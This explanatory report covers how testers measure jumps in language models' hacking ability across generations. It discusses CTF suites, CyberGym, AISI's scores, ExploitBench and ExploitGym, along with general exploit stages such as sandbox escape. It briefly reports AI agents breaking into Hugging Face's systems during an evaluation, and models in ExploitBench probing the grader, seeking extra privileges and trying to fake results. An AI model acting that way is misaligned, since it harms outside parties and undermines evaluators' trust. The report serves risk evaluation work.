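# Measuring sharp jumps in AI hacking ability between model generations

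## What counts as a jump in offensive cyber capability?

Offensive cyber capability is how well an AI model can find flaws in computer systems, turn them into working attacks and carry an attack through. The models covered here are large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can also write programs and run them when given the tools. Developers release new versions every few months. Before each release, developers and the government bodies that test alongside them want to know how much better the new version is at attacking computers than the last one. A jump is a rise in capability much larger than expected from the earlier trend.

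In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, presented what looked like a jump in offensive cyber capability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Most comparisons show a smaller difference. A score depends on which ability the test measures and how the testers ran it, and people who agree on the score can still disagree about whether it is a jump.

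### Three abilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Finding one might mean searching a program for a line of code that could corrupt the computer's memory. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maintainers do not yet know about.

Finding a flaw is separate from building an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to do something the system should forbid. Most flaws would take much more work to turn into exploits. A researcher who has found a flaw will often write a "proof of concept", typically an input that crashes the program. Anthropic points out that this shows only that the flaw is reachable, not that an attacker could cause harm with it. The top result in many exploit tests is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program they choose on the target.

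Even that usually gives access to only one machine. An intruder who wants a company's records has to work out what else is on the network, gain further access and reach the machine that holds them, and something will go wrong on the way. Testers measure this third ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack through many linked steps. Irregular, a company that tests models in cooperation with their developers, has a benchmark of multi-stage attacks for the same purpose. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists planning, adaptation and recovery from failures among the things the company examines.

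These abilities do not improve together. A month before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a clear advance in building exploits but an uncertain one in finding flaws.

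Part of the explanation is that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which left less room for improvement. Searching for flaws also tolerates failure, because many copies of a model can each look at a different part of a program and one success among hundreds is enough. A weaker model with a larger budget can therefore keep pace with a stronger one. Exploits and network attacks require a series of steps, and one failed step can stop the whole attack. Suppose an attack needs twenty steps in a row and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It completes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). At 95% reliability per step, it completes about 36%. Real attacks are messier because a model can often retry a failed step, but a modest all-round improvement can still greatly increase how often a long attack succeeds. This fits the account by Carlini and colleagues, who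 wrote that the new abilities came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for them.

Many tests mix these abilities, which is hard to tell from their names. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security puzzle, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a secret string, which usually requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it. In CyberGym, a large collection of past vulnerabilities, the model is given a description of the flaw and only has to cause a crash. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs CVE-Bench, a benchmark of vulnerable web applications, without giving the model a description of the flaw or the source code, so a better score could come from finding flaws better, exploiting them better, or both.

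### How a test works

A language model by itself only produces text, so engineers test it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Carlini and colleagues use a simple harness to hunt for bugs. They start a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection, and load it with the target program and its source code. Inside it they run Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, with the model under test, and ask it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a guess, runs the program to check the guess, and repeats this as often as necessary. It then reports a bug or states that it found none.

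The testers also decide how long the model may keep trying, usually by setting a token budget. This limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run some of its cyber ranges with 100 million tokens per attempt. A model that is still making progress when the budget runs out gets the same score as one that got stuck at the same point earlier.

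A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is its success rate on a single attempt. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1, that is 10% with one attempt and 81% with sixteen, and either figure would be accurate in a headline about the model.

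A benchmark can easily check whether a model has obtained a secret string or caused a crash. But the model may have done so through a different flaw from the one being tested, so ExploitGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, uses a second language model to judge whether the exploit relied on the intended flaw. Other benchmarks give partial credit. ExploitBench, for example, ranks sixteen capabilities, with arbitrary code execution at the top, so its scores distinguish a model that gets halfway from one that gets nowhere.

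Finally, testers usually switch off the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block what gets through. With these on, a refusal would count as a failure, and the score would reflect both what the model can do and what its developer permits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that its results do not describe the models as the public uses them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly notes that its figures reflect a level of access meant for vetted defenders, not the default product.

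Because all these choices affect the result, it helps to distinguish demonstrated capability from latent capability. Demonstrated capability is what a model did under the conditions of a given test. Latent capability is what the same model could do with full effort or better elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through the harness, the budget, prompting or further training. A working exploit proves that the model can build it, once someone has checked that the model neither cheated nor remembered the answer. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a different harness or budget. When OpenAI writes of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", it is inferring latent capability from demonstrated results, as any developer must.

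A score can therefore rise sharply with no change in latent capability because the testers improved the harness after testing the previous model. A tight budget can also keep the score flat while the model improves, by stopping both versions at the same point.

### Three meanings of "jump"

The terms used for a jump in offensive cyber capability are imprecise. Carlini and colleagues wrote of a "substantial leap" and Irregular of a "sharp increase", while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, titled a blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Such phrases can mean any of three claims.

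The simplest claim is that the new model solves many more tasks than its predecessor. A stronger claim is that it breaks from the trend, which requires plotting earlier models' scores by date, extending the line and showing that the new model lies well above it. Epoch AI does this by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index and expressing the gap in months. A model is six months ahead if it gets the score that the line forecast for half a year later. The third claim is that the model has crossed a threshold that matters in practice, from never managing something to sometimes managing it, or from sometimes to reliably. Occasional success is enough for an attacker who can retry easily without being detected, but an attacker whose first failure will alert the defenders needs something closer to reliable success.

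An invented example shows that a large difference, a break from trend and a first success on a task need not occur together. A developer releases a model every four months and gives each one ten attempts at the same 100 tasks. The first four models solve 10, 30, 50 and 70 tasks. The last rise is a large difference but not a break from trend, because each earlier release also added 20 tasks. The hardest task is the complete takeover of a small practice network, which none of the four models has achieved. The fifth model solves 73 tasks, which is a small difference and well short of the 90 that the trend predicted, but it completes the takeover in two of its ten attempts. Judged by the total, progress appears to have stalled, even though the model can now sometimes complete the task that a defender would worry about most.

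Whether a rise counts as a jump also depends on the earlier trend. If the earlier models had solved 46, 48 and then 50 tasks, and the next model solved 70, the same 20-task rise would put that model 18 tasks above the trend line. At the earlier pace of two tasks every four months, it would be three years ahead of the trend.

Strictly, only a break from trend counts as a jump. A difference in score means little unless we know how fast scores were already rising, and a model that is exactly on trend can still cross a practical threshold. For release decisions, that threshold probably matters more than a break from trend, but it is easy to misjudge from a few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail every attempt in about 35% of ten-attempt tests, so a record of no successes may only mean that the model was tested too few times.

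### The models and their predecessors

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns eight models from two developers.

| Model | Developer | Date | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | in use by March 2026 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | before mid-June 2026 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026, restricted access | Claude Mythos Preview |
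| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June 2026, preview for vetted partners | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026, restricted access | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic's succession is harder to trace. Opus is a separate series that continued after Mythos appeared, but Opus 4.6 serves as the predecessor here because Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with it. With Mythos 5, Anthropic began releasing its strongest model in two forms. Poireault (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* that Mythos 5 stayed restricted, while Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, was available to everyone. This was still the arrangement in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*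 (2026) described the pair as one underlying model with different safeguards. Testing Mythos therefore also shows what the public model could do if its safeguards failed.

OpenAI's sequence of models is easier to follow. The company previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its baseline throughout. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

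Comparing a Claude model with a GPT model is harder than comparing either with its own predecessor. Within a family, one team can run both models through the same harness with the same budget. Across families, outsiders often have to rely on what each company published. Epoch AI had this problem when it assembled its index. For CTF tasks, OpenAI reports pass@12, drawn from sixteen attempts, while AISI reports the average success of single attempts on a different set of puzzles. OpenAI also runs only 34 of the 40 applications in CVE-Bench. Scores within a family can be hard to compare too. OpenAI rebuilt its CTF setup before GPT-5, so its earlier and later scores do not form one series. The best remedy is an outside tester who gives every developer's model the same tasks, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the results of its multi-stage benchmark are comparable across developers.

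Testers also need to specify which version of a model they tested. In the spring of 2026, people argued over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that some of the disagreement came from tests of an early checkpoint, a version saved during training. That checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the version Anthropic's partners received in April under the same name was much stronger.

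### Why the answer has to come before release

While a model is unreleased, its developer can still choose who gets it and with which safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start securing important systems before comparable models became widely available. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. On 7 August, it had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the most serious level of cyber capability in its own classification. If either company had taken these steps after a general release, everyone would already have been exposed to the model it was worried about.

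A jump in capability can also matter before the model is released. OpenAI says serious harm can come from people misusing a model or from the model taking actions that nobody authorised. Unauthorised actions can happen inside the company during training or testing, as they did when OpenAI's agents, during a cyber evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

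Capability is different from damage done. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that at the beginning of November, experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. By then the strongest models had been finding vulnerabilities for more than six months.

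Three weeks later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the details in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, do not point to a jump at the frontier. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools offered nothing that a typical attacker lacked before. They combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, which gave them speed, scale and persistence. Such harm can grow without any new model, as the tools spread and get cheaper.

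## What do capture-the-flag tests show, and when do they stop separating models?

Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions between human security teams. Each task is a small system with a deliberate weakness and a secret string, called the flag, hidden behind it. Anyone who submits the flag solves the task, however they found it. Testers of language models use almost the same format. They give the model the task description, any accompanying files and a computer with standard security tools, and a short program compares the model's answer with the flag.

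Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. It grouped the tasks by the skill they need, such as exploiting a flawed website, breaking a badly designed cipher, working out what a program does without its source code (reverse engineering), or getting from one machine to another on a network. Anthropic also rates each task's difficulty from 0 to 10, based on how hard the flaw is to find and exploit and how much specialist knowledge that takes. An easy task should take a person less than an hour and a half and a hard one more than four hours, though Anthropic says these times are very rough.

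Grading takes almost no effort because no expert has to read the model's work and a model is very unlikely to guess the flag. Testers can reset the target and run the task repeatedly (thirty times in Anthropic's case), or reuse it a year later on a new model. They could also draw on many existing tasks from competitions, often with records of how quickly humans had solved each one.

InterCode-CTF appeared in 2023 with 100 tasks, and Cybench followed in 2024 with 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the best model on Cybench at first was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without help. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than eleven minutes. By early 2026 Anthropic was reporting single-attempt success rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and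 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It then declared the benchmark saturated, meaning its scores no longer separated better models from worse ones.

Old competition tasks also carry a risk of contamination, because contestants often publish their solutions afterwards and a model may have read them in training. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of the AI risk research group Palisade Research, avoided this in *GPT-5 at CTFs* by entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions with new tasks. They pasted most tasks into ChatGPT or a similar tool and sent back the error message if a solution failed. Among teams that solved at least one task, GPT-5 came 25th of 368 in the hardest competition, and 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two.

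These ranks show that a widely available model could compete with good human teams in 2025. They are less useful for measuring a jump, because the next model would face different tasks and different rivals, some of whom now use AI themselves. The solving times can also mislead. GPT-5 broke one flawed signature scheme in 35 minutes, while the median human team took almost six hours. But the human times are measured from when the organisers published the task, so they include any time a team spent sleeping or working on other tasks.

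### How far apart are AISI's scores?

AISI's own suite has 95 tasks in four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, so it can express a model's ability as a length of time. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

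AISI soon repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 included. Every leading model now solved the basic tasks, and GPT-5.5 succeeded 99% of the time on the "practitioner" tier just below the top, so only the expert tasks were still useful for comparing the strongest models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the expert-task averages, shown here with AISI's margins of error: 71.4% (±8.0) for GPT-5.5, 68.6% (±8.7) for Mythos Preview, 52.4% (±9.8) for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% (±10.0) for Claude Opus 4.7.

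If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, that is √(8.0² + 9.8²) ≈ 12.7 points. This is a 95% margin if AISI's figures are too, as margins of error often are. AISI's figures may instead be standard errors, which measure the typical size of a chance fluctuation, and then the 95% margin on the difference would be about twice as large.

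| Pair | Gap (points) | Margin if ± is a 95% interval | Margin if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview | 2.8 | 11.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 22.8 | 12.8 | 25.1 |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 | 16.2 | 13.1 | 25.7 |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 27.4 |

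The margins are probably standard errors rather than 95% intervals. All four scores are whole multiples of 1/105, which fits 21 tasks with five attempts each, and AISI does average five attempts. A model tends to solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never, so with only 21 tasks the standard error would be about 8 to 10 points. If the margins are standard errors, no gap in the table is large enough to separate the models, whereas 95% intervals would put GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

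Even so, the larger gaps are probably real. The models faced the same suite, so an unlucky choice of tasks lowers all their scores and mostly cancels out when they are compared. If the results of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.7 across tasks, the wider margin of error on their difference shrinks from 24.8 points to about 14, which is smaller than the 19-point gap. On that assumption, GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by between 5 points and more than 30.

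It is unclear which of the top two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, ranks first. Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6% between AISI's two publications, a bigger difference than the gap between the two models.

### CyberGym and real code

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the designer chooses the flaw and keeps the program small enough for a competition. CyberGym uses real programs, some with millions of lines of code. Its 1,507 tasks are vulnerabilities that Google's automated bug-finding service found in open-source software and that the maintainers have since fixed. In the version that most developers report, the model gets the unfixed code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes that code but not the fixed version. Grading can still be automated, which makes a benchmark this large possible.

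When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best combinations of model and harness solved about 20% of it, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. Ten months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6.

The following week, a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* revised Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8%, because the company had changed its harness settings to draw out more of the model's cyber ability. This narrowed the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview from about 16 points to 9, even though Opus 4.6 itself had not changed.

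With 1,507 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is only about 3 points, while the new settings moved one model's score by 7. A larger benchmark therefore solves the problem of chance variation that AISI has with its 21 or so expert tasks, but it doesn't correct for running models with different harness settings. It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview already had the better settings. If it did not, its score was too low as well, and the true gap could be wider than 9 points.

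### Why scores level off

A new model can gain points on a fixed benchmark only by solving tasks that its predecessors failed, so there is less room for visible improvement as those tasks run out. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench tasks ten times each on Mythos Preview, and the model solved every one every time. Opus 4.6 also scored 100% after Anthropic corrected for a grader that had marked some right answers as wrong. The two models therefore looked equally good on Cybench, even though in the same month Mythos Preview was building hundreds of Firefox exploits and Opus 4.6 almost none.

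Many benchmarks level off below 100% because some of their tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the true maximum is lower, because the instructions do not make it clear that only the described flaw counts, and a model that crashes the program through a different flaw scores nothing for that task. When any crash counts, leading models succeed at least 95% of the time.

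depthfirst lists further causes, such as descriptions that do not match the repair. It reports that several companies now claim more than 90%, and warns that a difference between 90% and 95% may come from tuning a system to the benchmark. The company has an in-house test of its own to promote, but on the ceiling it agrees with Epoch AI.

Even on a benchmark without faulty tasks, percentage points become misleading near the top. A rise from 90% to 95% sounds like half as much progress as a rise from 40% to 50%. But the model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its failures, while the one that goes from 40% to 50% has cut them by only a sixth. We can see this better with odds, the number of successes for each failure:

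- From 40% to 50%, the odds go from 0.67 to 1, which is a factor of 1.5.
- From 90% to 95%, they go from 9 to 19, which is a factor of 2.1.

The case for odds comes from item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to put the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability p, where

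ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

Each extra unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by about 2.7, whatever its starting level. On this scale, a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 0.4 units, and a rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75. The conversion is only approximate for a total score, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

The same progress can seem to be slowing when measured in percentage points and speeding up when measured in odds. Anthropic's original Cybench scores of 60%, 79% and 93% rise by 19 points and then by 14, while the corresponding odds of success rise by a factor of 2.5 and then by a factor of 3.5.

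Odds also magnify grading mistakes. A model that scores 93% has few failures left, so a handful of wrongly graded answers changes its odds a lot. For example, correcting the grading raised Opus 4.6's score from 93% to 100% and its odds from 13 to infinity.

The same calculation for CyberGym depends more on the harness settings than on the exact ceiling. With Opus 4.6's corrected score, Mythos Preview's odds of success are 1.7 times those of Opus 4.6 if the ceiling is 100%, and 2.0 times if it is 95%. With the uncorrected score, the ratios would be 2.5 and 3.0.

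Saturation, along with confusion over checkpoints, was also one reason people disagreed in the spring of 2026 about whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were close to the maximum. Newer tests of exploit building, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were not yet saturated and showed a clear difference.

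### When every model scores zero

A test can also fail to separate models because it is too hard. On Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, according to Epoch AI's collection of scores. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark may still differ in ability, and either may be close to its first success.

Suppose two models each make 105 independent attempts at expert tasks. One has a 2% chance of success per attempt and will fail all 105 about one time in eight. The other has a 0.01% chance and will nearly always fail them all. Both can score zero, although their odds of success differ by a factor of about 200. If a successor then scores 20%, its odds are about 12 times those of the stronger old model and 2,500 times those of the weaker one. If both old models scored zero, a chart would show the same jump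 from zero to 20% in either case.

Models scored zero on AISI's expert tier before April 2025. Later scores show that models became able to solve such tasks, but the earlier zeros cannot show whether ability had already been rising steadily. Evidence of that has to come from the easier tiers, where scores were rising while the expert tier was still at zero. Models have since saturated the easier tiers, so distinguishing between models now depends on the expert tasks.

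Cybench uses partial credit as another way round the problem. It divides each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the vulnerability, so a model that never reaches the flag can still score. In this mode, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, at a time when no model could solve more than 17.5% of the tasks unaided. But the questions also guide the model towards the answer, so the score is weak evidence of how it would do alone.

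### Comparing models by how they solve easy tasks

Harder tasks take time to write and check, and models may already be able to solve them by the time the tasks are ready. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October paper by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tries to get more information from existing tasks. Two models that both find the flag leave different transcripts, which record their reasoning, their commands and the results. One might go almost straight to the flaw while the other spends most of its time on dead ends. The paper examines whether such differences can predict how well a model does on harder tasks.

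To check the predictions, the study used past models to imitate saturation. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and called a task saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. It set the other tasks aside. The cybersecurity tasks included 39 from Cybench and 78 from InterCode-CTF.

A language model judge then read two successful transcripts of the same saturated task, one from a new model and one from an older model, and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, in case the order affected its choice. It also compared the older models with each other. The researchers already knew those models' abilities, so they used these comparisons to work out how to turn the judge's preferences into an estimate of ability. They then checked each new model's estimate against its actual results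 on the harder tasks, using item response theory to put everything on one scale.

For sixteen models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, both across four subjects and in cybersecurity alone. The baseline, which gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, had errors of 1.37 across the four subjects and 1.39 in cybersecurity.

That is about a fivefold improvement, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress at all. Comparing the error with a real step between generations is more informative. A squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units. The strongest cyber model in the early-2026 group, GLM-5.1, was about 0.8 units above the strongest from late 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2. The method should detect a very large jump, but it could easily make an ordinary step look small or large.

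The result also depends on how strictly one defines saturation. In the main experiment, the new models still failed some of the "saturated" tasks. Keeping only tasks that every old and new model had solved, which is closer to the situation on Cybench today, raised the error in cybersecurity from 19% to 40% of the baseline's, so the transcripts still contained useful information, but less than before.

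Access to the transcripts is another difficulty. In cybersecurity, removing either the model's reasoning or its tool use from the transcripts made the error almost four times as large, and developers of the strongest closed models usually hide the reasoning from outsiders. The judge beat the baseline on all six closed models tested without access to their reasoning, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But those tests covered only programming tasks, so we do not know how well the judge would work for hacking.

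The worst failure was in mathematics, on the first reasoning models in the sample, which were released in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before they answer. Judges from the previous generation underestimated these five models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, but the error was small for three ordinary models from the same period. Elsewhere the judge stayed accurate even when new models were well ahead of the old ones, so large improvements alone apparently don't cause the error. The method fails when a new kind of model solves tasks in an unfamiliar way, and new kinds of model are a likely source of jumps.

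The judges also make mistakes that a careful human marker would catch. In one physics example, the judge preferred an answer for its full derivation but missed an error in it. Still, the comparisons cost only about $55 to $105 for a half-year's models, far less than a new benchmark. They are worth trying for a tester who already has the transcripts, as long as nobody treats a reassuring estimate as proof that a new model is ordinary.

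### What the puzzles leave out

A contestant in a CTF knows that there is a flaw and that somebody has found a way to exploit it. An attacker examining a real program knows neither, and may spend days on code that has no usable flaw. CyberGym uses real code but gives the model a description of what to look for, so it also leaves out much of the search. In both kinds of test, nobody is watching for intruders, and a clumsy attempt has no consequences.

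AISI notes that even its expert capture-the-flag tasks test specific skills in isolation, so a model could excel at every kind of task and still lose track of an operation that would take a human expert days or weeks.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results, and that CyberGym and work on real software better reflected what its models could do. Its later summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities named only evaluations that tested exploit building or work on real software.

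Capture-the-flag puzzles are still worth running because a low score remains informative, even though a high score no longer distinguishes the strongest models. Anthropic argued that a model that cannot solve its tasks on insecure server software is unlikely to carry out an attack alone or to be much help to an expert. A developer can run such tasks on every checkpoint during training and reserve the tests that take more work for the checkpoints that pass. If a strong model suddenly does badly, the harness is probably broken or the model is refusing to cooperate, and it is better to find this out before running the more demanding tests.

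CTFs also still separate weaker models. The open models from early 2026 in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* differed by about one unit of cyber ability, which is more than the gap between the best models of one half-year and the next. Anyone can download these models and run them without a developer's safeguards, and attackers used cheap open models, among other tools, in the attacks that the NCSC reported in November.

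## How do tests of exploit building separate one generation from the next?

CyberGym gives a model full marks for crashing a program, which is much easier than taking control of it. Most flaws in such benchmarks let a program read or write memory that it should not touch, and almost any stray write can crash the program. Fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program random inputs, cause such crashes without any understanding of the code. To take control, an attacker must write specific values at specific memory addresses, which requires working out where things are in memory even though modern systems rearrange it each time a program starts. Before they can redirect the program to their own instructions, the attacker must also turn one erratic error into reliable building blocks, called primitives, such as the ability to read or write any address.

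*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark of exploit building was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic presented the model in April 2026. Two harder academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within weeks.

### How ExploitBench works

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests exploit building on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The benchmark leaves V8's normal defences on, including the heap sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects so that corrupting an object does not give an attacker access to the rest of the program.

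The model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It can rebuild and debug V8 freely and submit unlimited attempts to the grader, but the run ends after 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by tool use. Lee and Brumley preferred a turn limit to a limit on money or hours, which would penalize models with high prices or slow servers. The average run cost about $204 for Mythos Preview and $30 for Claude Opus 4.7.

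The grader checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, with tier 1 the highest. The table covers five of the nine tested models and shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each level on in at least one of three runs.

| Tier | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
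| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | Build primitives inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | Get at memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Run any code it chooses | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model could try to fake many of these capabilities, for instance by printing the output the grader expects. Lee and Brumley therefore built most of the checks into V8 itself. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader hides a random number that the exploit has to return. The grader runs every such check three times, with memory arranged differently each time, and the exploit must pass all three, so it can't rely on an address copied from an earlier run. For arbitrary code execution, the exploit must make the operating system record a random string in a place ordinary JavaScript cannot reach.

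These precautions were necessary. In an audit of the main runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses, none of which had earned credit. In 19 other cases, a model had probed the grader or tried to get extra privileges on the test machine, which the set-up blocked. A drawback of the rule of three is that an exploit that works only sometimes scores nothing.

Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws in the standard harness and on 16 in a variant that prompts a model to keep going. Cheng and colleagues combine the two results and report 21 of 41 flaws, with six attempts allowed at each. No other model reached code execution on any flaw in either variant, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw using OpenAI's own programming tool as the harness. Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models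 and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results, while Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements.

### What partial credit adds

A pass-or-fail test would have recorded 18 successes for Mythos Preview and none for the other eight models, hiding the clear difference between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 can rarely trigger a flaw, while Opus 4.7 builds primitives on twelve flaws but cannot escape the sandbox.

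The tiers also show that Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 was largest in escaping the sandbox, which it did for 21 flaws while Opus 4.7 did so for none. It triggered about one and a half times as many flaws as Opus 4.7, a difference that a crash benchmark would pick up. Lee and Brumley say that once Mythos Preview has primitives inside the sandbox, its chance of getting out is close to 1, but they calculate this only for flaws where it did get out. By their own counts, it got out for 21 of the 35 flaws where it had those primitives, or 60%, so the sandbox still stopped it fairly often.

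Results also depended on the kind of flaw. Weaker models built their primitives mostly on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, where the relevant code is small and self-contained. They built none on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript as it runs, which require reasoning across many stages of processing. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds.

Partial credit can give some warning of a jump before any model completes an exploit. According to Cheng and colleagues, models began to build primitives inside the sandbox with Opus 4.6, so scores on the middle tiers were already rising while the top tier's score was still zero. But the tiers are not evenly spaced, and nobody could have predicted from Opus 4.6's progress how soon a model would get past the sandbox. The lowest tier is almost uninformative because the patch shows the model where the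 faulty code is.

### ExploitGym and its unknown ceiling

ExploitBench covers a single program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers 898 patched flaws, of which 520 are from ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an attack that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret string. The defences are off in the main experiment.

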